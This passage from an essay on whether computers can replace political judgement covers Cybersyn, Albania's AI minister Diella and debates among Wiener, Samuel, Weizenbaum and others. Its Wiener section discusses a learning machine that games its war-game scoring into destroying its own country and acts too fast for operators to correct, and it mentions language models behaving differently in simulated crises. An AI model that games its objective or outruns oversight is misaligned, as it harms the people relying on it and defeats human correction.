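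Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who had argued for socialist planning in the 1930s, replied to Hayek and other critics in "The Computer and the Market" (1967). They had said that planners could never solve the many equations needed to plan an economy. Lange answered that a computer could now solve them in less than a second, and he called the market a calculating device from before the electronic age.

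He was too optimistic about the computers of his own time. With the textbook method, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of products, so doubling the products makes the calculation take eight times as long. A million products would need about 3 × 10^17 steps. A good Soviet computer of the late 1960s performed about a million steps a second, so it would have needed some 10,000 years. Today's largest supercomputers could in principle finish in about a second. Much quicker methods also exist, because most products use only a few others directly. The planners have largely won the part of the argument that concerns calculation.

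Hayek's argument was mainly about getting the facts, however, and here computers have helped less. A supermarket chain can now see what every shop sold in the past hour, but sales records do not show what customers would have bought if the shops had stocked it. Writers who favour planning often point out that such chains plan on a scale comparable to some national economies. But these chains plan using prices from the wider market, and one that plans badly enough loses customers to competitors and may close. A national planner would have to replace both the prices and the competitors.

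Prices leave things out too. They reflect a rich man's wish for a second yacht but not a poor man's need for medicine he cannot afford, and a factory owner may pay nothing for the smoke the factory produces. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against running an entire economy from one computer, but weaker against a government that does a few things the market does badly, such as cleaning the air.

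### Cybersyn

Engineers in Chile got further than Glushkov with far less equipment. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970 and nationalised many of the country's large companies faster than the government could learn to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development corporation, wrote to ask for help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. The historian Eden Medina describes their project, Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

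Chile could spare only one large computer. But the previous government had bought several hundred telex machines, which send typed messages over a wire, and left them in storage. The team put them in factories and government offices and connected them to a control room in Santiago.

Beer reduced each factory's figures to ratios. Suppose a mill produces 60 tonnes of cloth a week, but could produce 80 with its present machines and supplies, and 100 if somebody removed the bottlenecks. Its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75. Its latency, the share of its potential that it could already reach, is 80/100, or 0.8. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.6. An official could use these ratios to compare a cloth mill with a cement works, and to see whether a mill needed better management or new investment.

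A computer program then looked for changes that mattered. Suppose the mill's performance drops from 0.6 to 0.5 one day. In the past, four out of five such drops have lasted only a day, so the chance of a lasting problem is 20 per cent. The next day's figure is also 0.5. If a low second figure follows half of the lasting problems but only one in twenty of the brief ones, the chance of a lasting problem is now:

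0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71 per cent

These figures are invented, but the program used the same kind of reasoning, and it could also recognise a slow decline. What happened next depended on an escalation rule:

1. The factory received the warning first, and nobody above it did.
2. Its staff had an agreed time to solve the problem.
3. If the figures did not recover, the warning went to the committee for that branch of industry.
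4. If the committee failed too, the warning went to the development corporation, and eventually to the government.

The operations room was at the top, and it has become the project's best-known image. Seven chairs stood in a circle, with buttons in the armrests to change the charts on the walls. The room had no table, so that nobody could hide behind papers. The team finished a prototype around the end of 1972, but the government never used the room to run the economy.

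The system's most important use came earlier and did not involve the program. In October 1972 the owners of Chile's lorries went on strike against Allende, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Food and fuel began to run out. Flores and his colleagues used the telex network to ask where supplies were, which roads were open and which drivers would still work. The network carried some 2,000 messages a day, and the government moved essential goods with about 200 lorries whose drivers were loyal. Beer later quoted a senior minister as saying that the government would have collapsed without these tools.

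That probably gives the network too much credit. Workers kept many factories open and organised deliveries themselves, and the strike ended in November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. But the telex machines clearly helped, because they let people pass on local knowledge within minutes, while it was still useful. Hayek's shipper could have told Santiago about his half-empty vessel before it sailed. The machines only supplied information to the people who decided what to do.

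Beer and his critics disagreed about whether Cybersyn spread power or concentrated it. He said it protected the factories' freedom, because the government heard only about problems the factories had failed to solve. When he explained the top level of his diagram of the system to Allende, he expected the president to see himself there. By Beer's account, Allende said, "At last, the people." But in January 1973 *The Observer*, a British newspaper, reported that a computer was running Chile, and other critics called the project a tool for controlling workers.

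The escalation rule supports Beer's view. However, a minister who wanted to see every factory's figures at once could have had the program changed in an afternoon, using the same wires and computer. Medina also found that the engineers who modelled the factories mostly consulted managers and technical staff, although Beer wanted workers to take part. Wiener had warned about the people in charge of such a machine, and in Chile the factories' freedom depended largely on those people continuing to follow the rule.

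Beer also designed a dial that people could use at home to show how content they were while watching a political broadcast. The government would see the total on a meter. He wanted people to be able to answer back without waiting for an election, but the total, much like Dubarle's statistical happiness, would not have shown who was miserable or why. The team built a few of the dials but never installed them across the country.

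By May 1973 Cybersyn had at least partly reached about a quarter of the nationalised companies. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende, and the new regime abandoned the project. Cybersyn had lasted less than two years, during an economic crisis, so it is impossible to say whether it would have improved production.

### Fuller's happy landing

Buckminster Fuller, the American designer known for geodesic domes, expected politicians to welcome the computer. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969), he wrote that it would resolve the deadlock between hostile leaders and ideologies. He observed that airline passengers sit calmly while instruments bring them down through fog at night. Politicians cannot risk giving way to an opponent, he argued, but all of them "can and will yield enthusiastically" to a computer that brings humanity in for a safe landing.

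This is perhaps the purest statement of the hope that machines could take over from politics, since Fuller expected every side to consent and nobody to lose. His point about pride is a good one, because two governments may both accept a border drawn by a neutral formula when neither could accept one drawn by the other. Szilard similarly meant his readers to find it easier to agree with dolphins than with Russians.

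But the passengers on an aircraft have all chosen the same destination. If half of them wanted to land in Moscow and half in Washington, better instruments would not settle the disagreement, and each half would want to choose who programmed them. A year after Fuller's book came out, Garbuzov fought a proposed computer system that would have served his own government's aims, because another department might control it.

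### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella a place in his government, at least in name. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he described it as a cabinet member that would oversee all public contracts and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU expects the country to reduce corruption first.

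Rama gave the same reason as the second half of premise 4, that a machine has no interests of its own. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where it is hard to treat everyone fairly.

Diella started as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. Pérez (2026) explains in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en* that the state's information agency created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The Albanian Government calls it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and counts 972,000 interactions by September 2025, with 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal. A video message of November 2026, in 24 Orë's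 *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, gives totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. A new version lets people ask for a document in ordinary language. These are the government's own figures, and they measure how much people use the website, not whether tenders have become more honest.

The opposition immediately objected that a minister has to be a person. The government replied, in a speech it had Diella deliver to parliament, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament, says constitution ‘doesn’t speak of chromosomes’*). Thirty-nine opposition members went to the Constitutional Court to challenge parts of two presidential decrees of September 2025, which had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

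The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises them. The decrees were addressed only to the prime minister and did not lay down general rules, so the court could not review them in this kind of case. The decrees also had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. The court described it as an AI platform that helps process data about tenders and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to it.

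Rama's government won the case, but on grounds that contradict the title it had given Diella. The majority held that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials, so Diella may legally do no more than advise or recommend. If the state uses AI in ways that affect people's rights, it must have a clear law, human supervision and a way to suspend the system if somebody may have tampered with it. Two of the judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought the provisions unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

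It is unclear whether Diella has done even that for tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, found that after a year its role in them was uncertain and the system was still under development. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), which summarises an investigation by a network of journalists, reports that the contracts under suspicion do not include Diella's own development. The allegations are unproven, but the people who build and instruct the software can still favour their relatives and friends.

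An official can favour a company without touching the software. Suppose two firms bid for a road. The program gives each firm a mark out of 100 for quality. It gives the lowest price 100 marks, and any other price proportionally fewer, then combines the two marks:

| | Price | Quality mark | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €1.0 million | 60 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
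| Firm B | €1.2 million | 90 | 85.3 | 86.7 |

The program calculates correctly in both cases, and nobody can bribe it. But an official who wants Firm B to win, and can guess roughly what each firm will offer, only has to make price count for 50 per cent when writing the rules. Both weightings are defensible, so the favour would be hard to prove. Software could still make corruption more difficult, though it would be less useful for guaranteeing that a tender is clean than for finding suspicious patterns, such as the same three companies taking turns to win.

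Diella's face has caused a separate dispute. The actor Anila Bisha had agreed to let the state use her face and voice for the assistant on e-Albania, but not for a minister. In February 2026, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha was suing the government, and Ta Nea put her claim at a million euros. Bisha said strangers now call her Diella and think she belongs to the government. In March, a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue.

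The government has kept expanding its plans. It promised members of parliament 83 more AI assistants by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* lists their tasks as recording sessions, summarising what a member has missed and suggesting replies in debates. In November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system. According to *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to collect papers for every bid. These are sensible uses of a computer, and much more modest than the promise of September 2025.

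Rama announced a second AI system for tenders, called Gjoni. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes a speech in which he said that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that losing companies would be able to check every page by hand. If officials also have to explain the weights and publish them before any bids arrive, a losing company could challenge the choice between 70 and 50 per cent as well as the arithmetic.

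## Can calculation replace political judgement at all?

Some critics raised objections that would stand even if every machine worked as its builders intended. Even with better software, for example, Albania's officials would still have to decide how much price should count in a tender. These critics mostly accepted that nuclear war leaves little room for error and that people judge badly under pressure (premises 1 and 2). They doubted that a formal procedure could replace judgement (premise 3), that a fast machine with no interests of its own would be safe (premise 4), and that people had reason to accept its decisions (premise 5).

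### Wiener's victory on points

In 1950 Wiener had mainly feared the people who might control a governing machine. Ten years later he argued that a machine could also ruin people who controlled it and meant well. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought it quite possible that governments would use learning machines to decide when to fire nuclear weapons. His worry went roughly like this:

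1. A learning machine needs experience, as a chess program needs a record of past games.
2. Nobody can give it experience of nuclear war, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first.
3. Its programmers therefore have to train it on war games, with rules that say who has won.
4. If those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points and destroys the country.

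Suppose, using invented figures, that a game gives one point for each enemy missile destroyed. An all-out attack would destroy 900 missiles, but the attacker would lose 40 of its own cities. A truce would destroy no missiles. The attack scores 900 and the truce 0, so the machine attacks. If the programmers then subtract 10 points for each lost city, the attack still scores 500. The machine would choose the truce only if they subtracted more than 22.5 points per city. The decision therefore depends on how many points somebody assigns to a city, and the machine will apply that number even if that person chose it carelessly.

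In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants people what they ask for on terms they would never have accepted. A couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation when their son dies in a factory accident.

People usually protect themselves from their own badly stated aims by watching what happens and changing course. Wiener saw two ways in which a machine could prevent this. It may act too fast for its operators to correct it, as when a car hits a wall before the driver can brake. Its operators may also not know that anything is wrong. He compared such operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they do not feel the position of their legs. The owner of an automatic bottle factory could have a working off switch and still go bankrupt, because he finds out about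 a huge stock of unsold bottles six months too late.

Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) links the point about speed to the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes in a chain reaction that investigators partly blamed on trading programs. Stock exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but nobody could undo a missile strike.

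Wiener's argument turns both halves of premise 4 into reasons against using the machine. Governments want a machine because it is fast, but its speed prevents them from supervising it effectively. They also want it because it has no interests of its own, but a general whose children live in one of the forty cities has an interest that the programmers forgot to include. Wiener accepted that fail-safe devices were useful against known dangers. An engineer who knows that a pump may break can design it to empty itself rather than explode. But such devices do little against dangers nobody has foreseen.

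### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play checkers (draughts), answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In the central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, unless it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what somebody has put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

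Samuel's own program makes this harder to accept. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not specify how much each one mattered. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it.

Suppose one move captures a piece but leaves the player with two fewer moves next turn, while another captures nothing and gives her two more. If a piece counts for 5 and an available move for 1, the capture scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the other move scores 2, so the program captures. If later games lead it to raise the value of an available move to 2, the capture scores 1 and the other move scores 4, so the program chooses the other move without anyone having told it to switch.

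Samuel could rightly reply that he had put in the procedure that produced the new weights. But then what people "put in" includes consequences they do not know about, and Wiener was worried about those consequences.

Samuel's point about the will is a good reply to anyone who fears that a computer might come to hate its owners, but Wiener feared a genie that is dangerous because it obeys. If the destruction of forty cities follows from the scoring rules, it is one of the derived intentions that Samuel described, so both men could be right about the same machine.

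Samuel's argument was stronger on blame. If a machine's intentions are really its programmers', as he held, an official who relies on the machine can't use it as an excuse. Wiener himself suspected that people liked machines partly because they could blame them, much as castaways draw lots to choose whom to eat. He expected the official who started the next atomic war to ease his conscience this way. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was essentially intellectual laziness.

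Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described the field as no threat and said that some problems ought "in all justice" to go to machines. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. No computer had started a war by then, but as far as anyone knows, no government had let a computer decide whether to start one, so those twenty years had not tested Wiener's example.

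### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and the judge

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. According to the Computer History Museum's *Read Me* (2026), he was horrified that people credited it with empathy. Angus (1979) writes in *Wisdom and Machines* that many people took ELIZA for a general solution, but Weizenbaum thought he had solved only a limited problem, because everyday conversation depends on its context.

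In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding means working out an answer by rules, which a computer can do. Choosing takes judgement about what is worth wanting, and he thought it could not be reduced to calculation. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Buchanan took the book to be about the immorality of giving computers work that only people ought to do.

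In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit in principle to the intelligence a computer could reach. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from someone who had grown up as a human being, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once asked Weizenbaum in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and his own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question a monstrous obscenity. In his review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy replied that vehement, vague moralising invites authoritarian abuse. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked for a definition of "obscenity" that would let a poor graduate student know whether he was guilty of it.

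More importantly, he argued in the same reply that unusual experience need not make a mind alien, since people who are deaf and blind have very different experiences from other people yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. He also argued, just as importantly, that when somebody puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are at fault, not rationality.

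A judge's sentence is a good test for both men, because the United States has made part of it a calculation. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987, the sum for a robbery might go like this:

1. Robbery starts at level 20.
2. Brandishing a gun adds 5.
3. Accepting responsibility for the crime takes off 3.
4. The total is 22, which for someone with no criminal record means 41 to 51 months in prison.

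Weizenbaum would call this deciding, and a clerk could do most of it. Step 3 is an exception, because somebody has to judge whether the robber has really accepted responsibility. Somebody also chose the 5 for the gun. If 41 months seems too harsh, McCarthy would sensibly tell us to criticise the 5 rather than the arithmetic. Research can help by finding out how often armed robbers injure people, but it cannot establish how many months a robber should serve for terrifying a shopkeeper. An assumption about that can be wrong without producing any error that a researcher could detect. Rapoport had similarly complained that strategists' vocabulary concealed their moral choices.

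The guidelines moved some choices from judges to the commission that wrote them. The commissioners are human too, so to object to a computer that applies their rules, Weizenbaum must also claim that somebody has to choose again in each case. A good argument for this claim is that no commission can list every relevant difference between cases beforehand. Two robbers may both be placed at level 22, although one wanted money for a holiday and the other needed it to pay a kidnapper. Federal judges have had more freedom to depart from the guidelines since 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory, though it did so to protect the right to a jury trial.

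A much better program might read the whole file, question the robber and notice the kidnapper. Weizenbaum would still say it did not understand what prison is like. The comparison with deaf and blind people does not fully answer this objection, since they have bodies and families and can fear being locked up. But most judges have never been in prison either, and rely on what others tell them. Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's intelligence is alien therefore seems too weak to disqualify it from passing sentence.

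He also argued that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that a cure that did this was no better than a lobotomy. McCarthy preferred to say that a lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He would have tested a computer psychiatrist for side effects as doctors test a drug, although in 1976 he thought it was too early to work on one.

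Researchers can study whether people feel that a court has treated them as human beings. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents in the 1980s and found that their willingness to accept the decisions of police and courts depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure was fair and had let them speak. A machine might do well on such a survey, since ELIZA's users also felt that somebody was listening. That feeling horrified Weizenbaum because nobody was listening. A survey can't settle his disagreement with McCarthy, which is about whether a convicted person is owed a judge who can understand and answer for the sentence, even if a program would have passed the same one.

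Courts have so far avoided the question by using programs only for advice. In 2016, in the case of Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, even though the company that made the program kept secret how it worked. The court did not allow the estimate to determine the sentence.

### Oakeshott and the cookery book

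Michael Oakeshott made a different argument against premise 3. In his essay "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but someone who has never cooked can follow every recipe in it and still make a bad dinner, because she can't recognise when the sauce looks right. She learns that by working beside an experienced cook.

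Oakeshott thought politics depends on practical knowledge even more than cooking does. His "Rationalist" treats only technical knowledge as knowledge, and so expects to govern from a book. This criticism was not partisan. Hayek had also stressed knowledge that people cannot put into words, but Oakeshott said that Hayek's plan to resist all planning, though it might be better than its opposite, belonged to the same style of politics.

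Kennedy had agreed beforehand to retaliate if a plane was shot down over Cuba, but when one was, he decided not to. This is a good example of political judgement, because he saw that the agreed instruction did not fit the situation before anybody had written a better one.

Critics of early computing said much the same about ordinary perception. In 1960 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out that people often do not know the basis on which they classify what they see. In those cases, programmers have no stated rule to write into a machine.

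But a machine may not need the rule. Wiener discussed this possibility in *God and Golem, Inc.*, using the example of translation. He did not believe that linguists would soon write a complete set of rules for good translation. He suggested that an expert translator should instead teach a machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils, until it needed only an occasional refresher course. One could test it by having one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second translate it back, then asking an English reader whether the meaning was still the same.

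Machine translation now works broadly as Wiener hoped, except that the machines learn from a vast number of texts rather than from one teacher. Large language models write grammatical English although nobody programmed the rules of grammar into them. Their success shows that machines can acquire some skills that people cannot write down as rules, contrary to what readers might infer from Oakeshott's essay.

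The success of language models does not refute Oakeshott's own claim, and in a way it supports him. Programmers who tried for decades to translate by written rules did worse than those who let a machine learn from practice. This success also gives little support to Leibniz's hope. He wanted opponents to be able to find the mistake in an argument, as Voisé did in the proof about the Polish throne. Running a language model is still arithmetic, which a clerk with unlimited time could in principle do by hand without understanding it, but nobody can find the mistake in an argument by checking billions of numbers that a machine has adjusted by itself.

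Learning from examples also requires a way to tell good examples from bad ones. A reader of Danish can say whether a Danish sentence makes sense. Wiener saw that many other activities have no criterion that people can easily reduce to formal rules, and politics is surely one of them. In September 1938 large crowds cheered the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, when he returned from Munich with an agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. A machine that learned statesmanship from that week's newspapers would have classed the agreement as a success. A year later Britain was at war with Germany, and the agreement became the standard example of a blunder. Historians still argue over whether Chamberlain gained useful time to rearm.

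Texts also leave out much of what an apprentice learns. A diplomat may report that the talks were cordial, but not that she stopped pressing because the man opposite had begun to fold his papers. A machine could learn such things from recordings, if they were made and it was also given the outcomes of the talks. Machine learning has shown that a skill need not be written down to be learned, but whether it can produce political skill remains open. Payne's simulated crises are not encouraging, because some of the language models in them behaved quite differently once they faced a deadline.

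### Habermas, Arendt and the authority to decide

Suppose a machine had learned everything a wise statesman knows, and its answers were always right. Premise 5 would still be missing.

In essays of the 1960s, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas contrasted two models of government. In one, politicians choose the aims and experts find the means. In the technocratic model, the experts' analysis of the situation leaves politicians nothing to choose, and they merely carry out what it requires. Habermas thought the technocratic model served as an ideology, because it presented questions about how people want to live together as technical problems, which gave citizens no reason to discuss them. He wanted experts and politicians to question each other continually, and the public to take part.

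Even correct traffic figures can't prove that a new motorway is needed, though its supporters might say they do. Whether saving ten minutes is worth losing a wood is a question for those who drive and those who walk there, and a report that only compares routes leaves it out.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt examined people who had governed in this way. In 1971 newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam that McNamara had ordered and Ellsberg had copied. Arendt's essay "Lying in Politics", published that year, described the "problem-solvers" who had brought game theory and systems analysis to Washington from universities and think tanks. She wrote that they "did not judge; they calculated". They were proud of being rational and looked for laws that would make politics predictable.

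Arendt's evidence is partly about bad calculation rather than missing authority. She pointed out that the CIA had concluded in 1964 that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would probably not fall quickly, with the possible exception of Cambodia. The problem-solvers had part of the answer to a question that McNamara later said nobody had asked, but they ignored it. A machine that used all the available facts would have done better, so this part of her case is an argument for improving the calculation.

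The government had kept its reasoning secret and misled Congress and the public, so even a correct policy would have lacked their informed consent. Arendt also doubted that politics could ever be predictable enough for calculation, because the people affected by an action can start something new themselves. In a passage from *The Human Condition* (1958) that Technology and Society quotes, she wrote that anyone who acts "acts into a medium where every reaction becomes a chain reaction".

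An advocate of the machine has a strong reply about authority, which is that citizens already obey many decisions they do not make and could not check. Judges send people to prison without asking the voters, and central banks set interest rates that cause some families to lose their homes. In 1993 the economist John Taylor suggested a formula for the interest rate: 2 per cent plus inflation, plus half of the amount by which inflation exceeds 2 per cent, plus half of the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 4 per cent and output normal, the rate would be 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 per cent. The economist Milton Friedman liked to say that a computer should replace the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. The advocate can then ask why people who accept a rate of 7 per cent from a committee should not accept it from a program.

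England tried something similar with exam grades in 2020. The pandemic had closed the schools, so pupils could not sit their A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Teachers estimated the grades, and the regulator used a formula to bring them into line with each school's past results. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the estimates. The regulator had a reasonable case, since the teachers would have given far more top grades than in any earlier year. But a good pupil could lose her university place because earlier pupils at her school had done poorly, and at first she could appeal only on narrow grounds. After pupils protested in the streets, the government dropped the formula, four days after publishing the results, and gave pupils their teachers' estimates where these were higher.

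The table compares what people can do about a decision they think wrong:

| | Can the person affected appeal? | Can elected politicians change the rule or remove whoever applies it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Yes, to a higher court | They can change the law, but removing a judge is deliberately difficult |
| Central bank | Not against an interest rate | They can change its legal aim and appoint a new governor |
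| Exam formula of 2020 | Hardly at first | Yes, and they did so within days |
| Kahn's Doomsday Machine | No | No |

Courts and central banks are independent but not permanent. People they harm can usually appeal, or vote for someone who will change the rules. A government could put a computer in the same position by publishing its formula, letting a human tribunal hear appeals and allowing parliament to repeal the scheme. The argument from legitimacy does not rule out such a computer, even for setting interest rates.

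It does rule out a machine that decides about nuclear war, because missiles would land before an appeal could be decided, and there may be no parliament left to learn from the mistake. The people most affected would also include foreigners who had no say in writing the rule. The same objections apply equally to a president who decides within ten minutes, since those foreigners did not elect him and an appeal would also come too late. Habermas's and Arendt's arguments therefore count against leaving such a decision to any person or machine acting alone, and give only modest support for preferring a human to a machine. The main difference is that voters can judge a president's character beforehand, and he can explain himself afterwards to any survivors.

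### How far better machines would help

Better machines weaken Oakeshott's objection more than any other, or at least the conclusion that people drew from it. Machines have already learned several skills that nobody could write down, and they may learn part of political skill too. The remaining problem is that there is no agreed test of good statesmanship, and a human apprentice would face it too.

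Progress in computing helps with one half of Wiener's objection and makes the other half worse. A program trained on millions of ordinary conversations can guess that someone who asks for £200 also wants his son to stay alive. But it may not act on that guess, and a faster machine leaves its operators less time to notice when it doesn't. When citizens disagree about what they want, there is also no single meaning for the machine to guess, so someone would still have to decide what value to put on a city.

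Weizenbaum's objection combines two arguments. The first, that a machine's intelligence would be alien to ours, grows weaker as machines improve, because learning from what people have written gives them much of the common background he thought they would lack. Such improvement doesn't weaken the second, that a convicted person is owed a human judge, because it never depended on how well a machine could pass sentence.

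Better machines do not strengthen premise 5. The 2020 exam formula would have needed a proper appeals procedure even if it had graded every pupil correctly, because no pupil could have known that it had done so.
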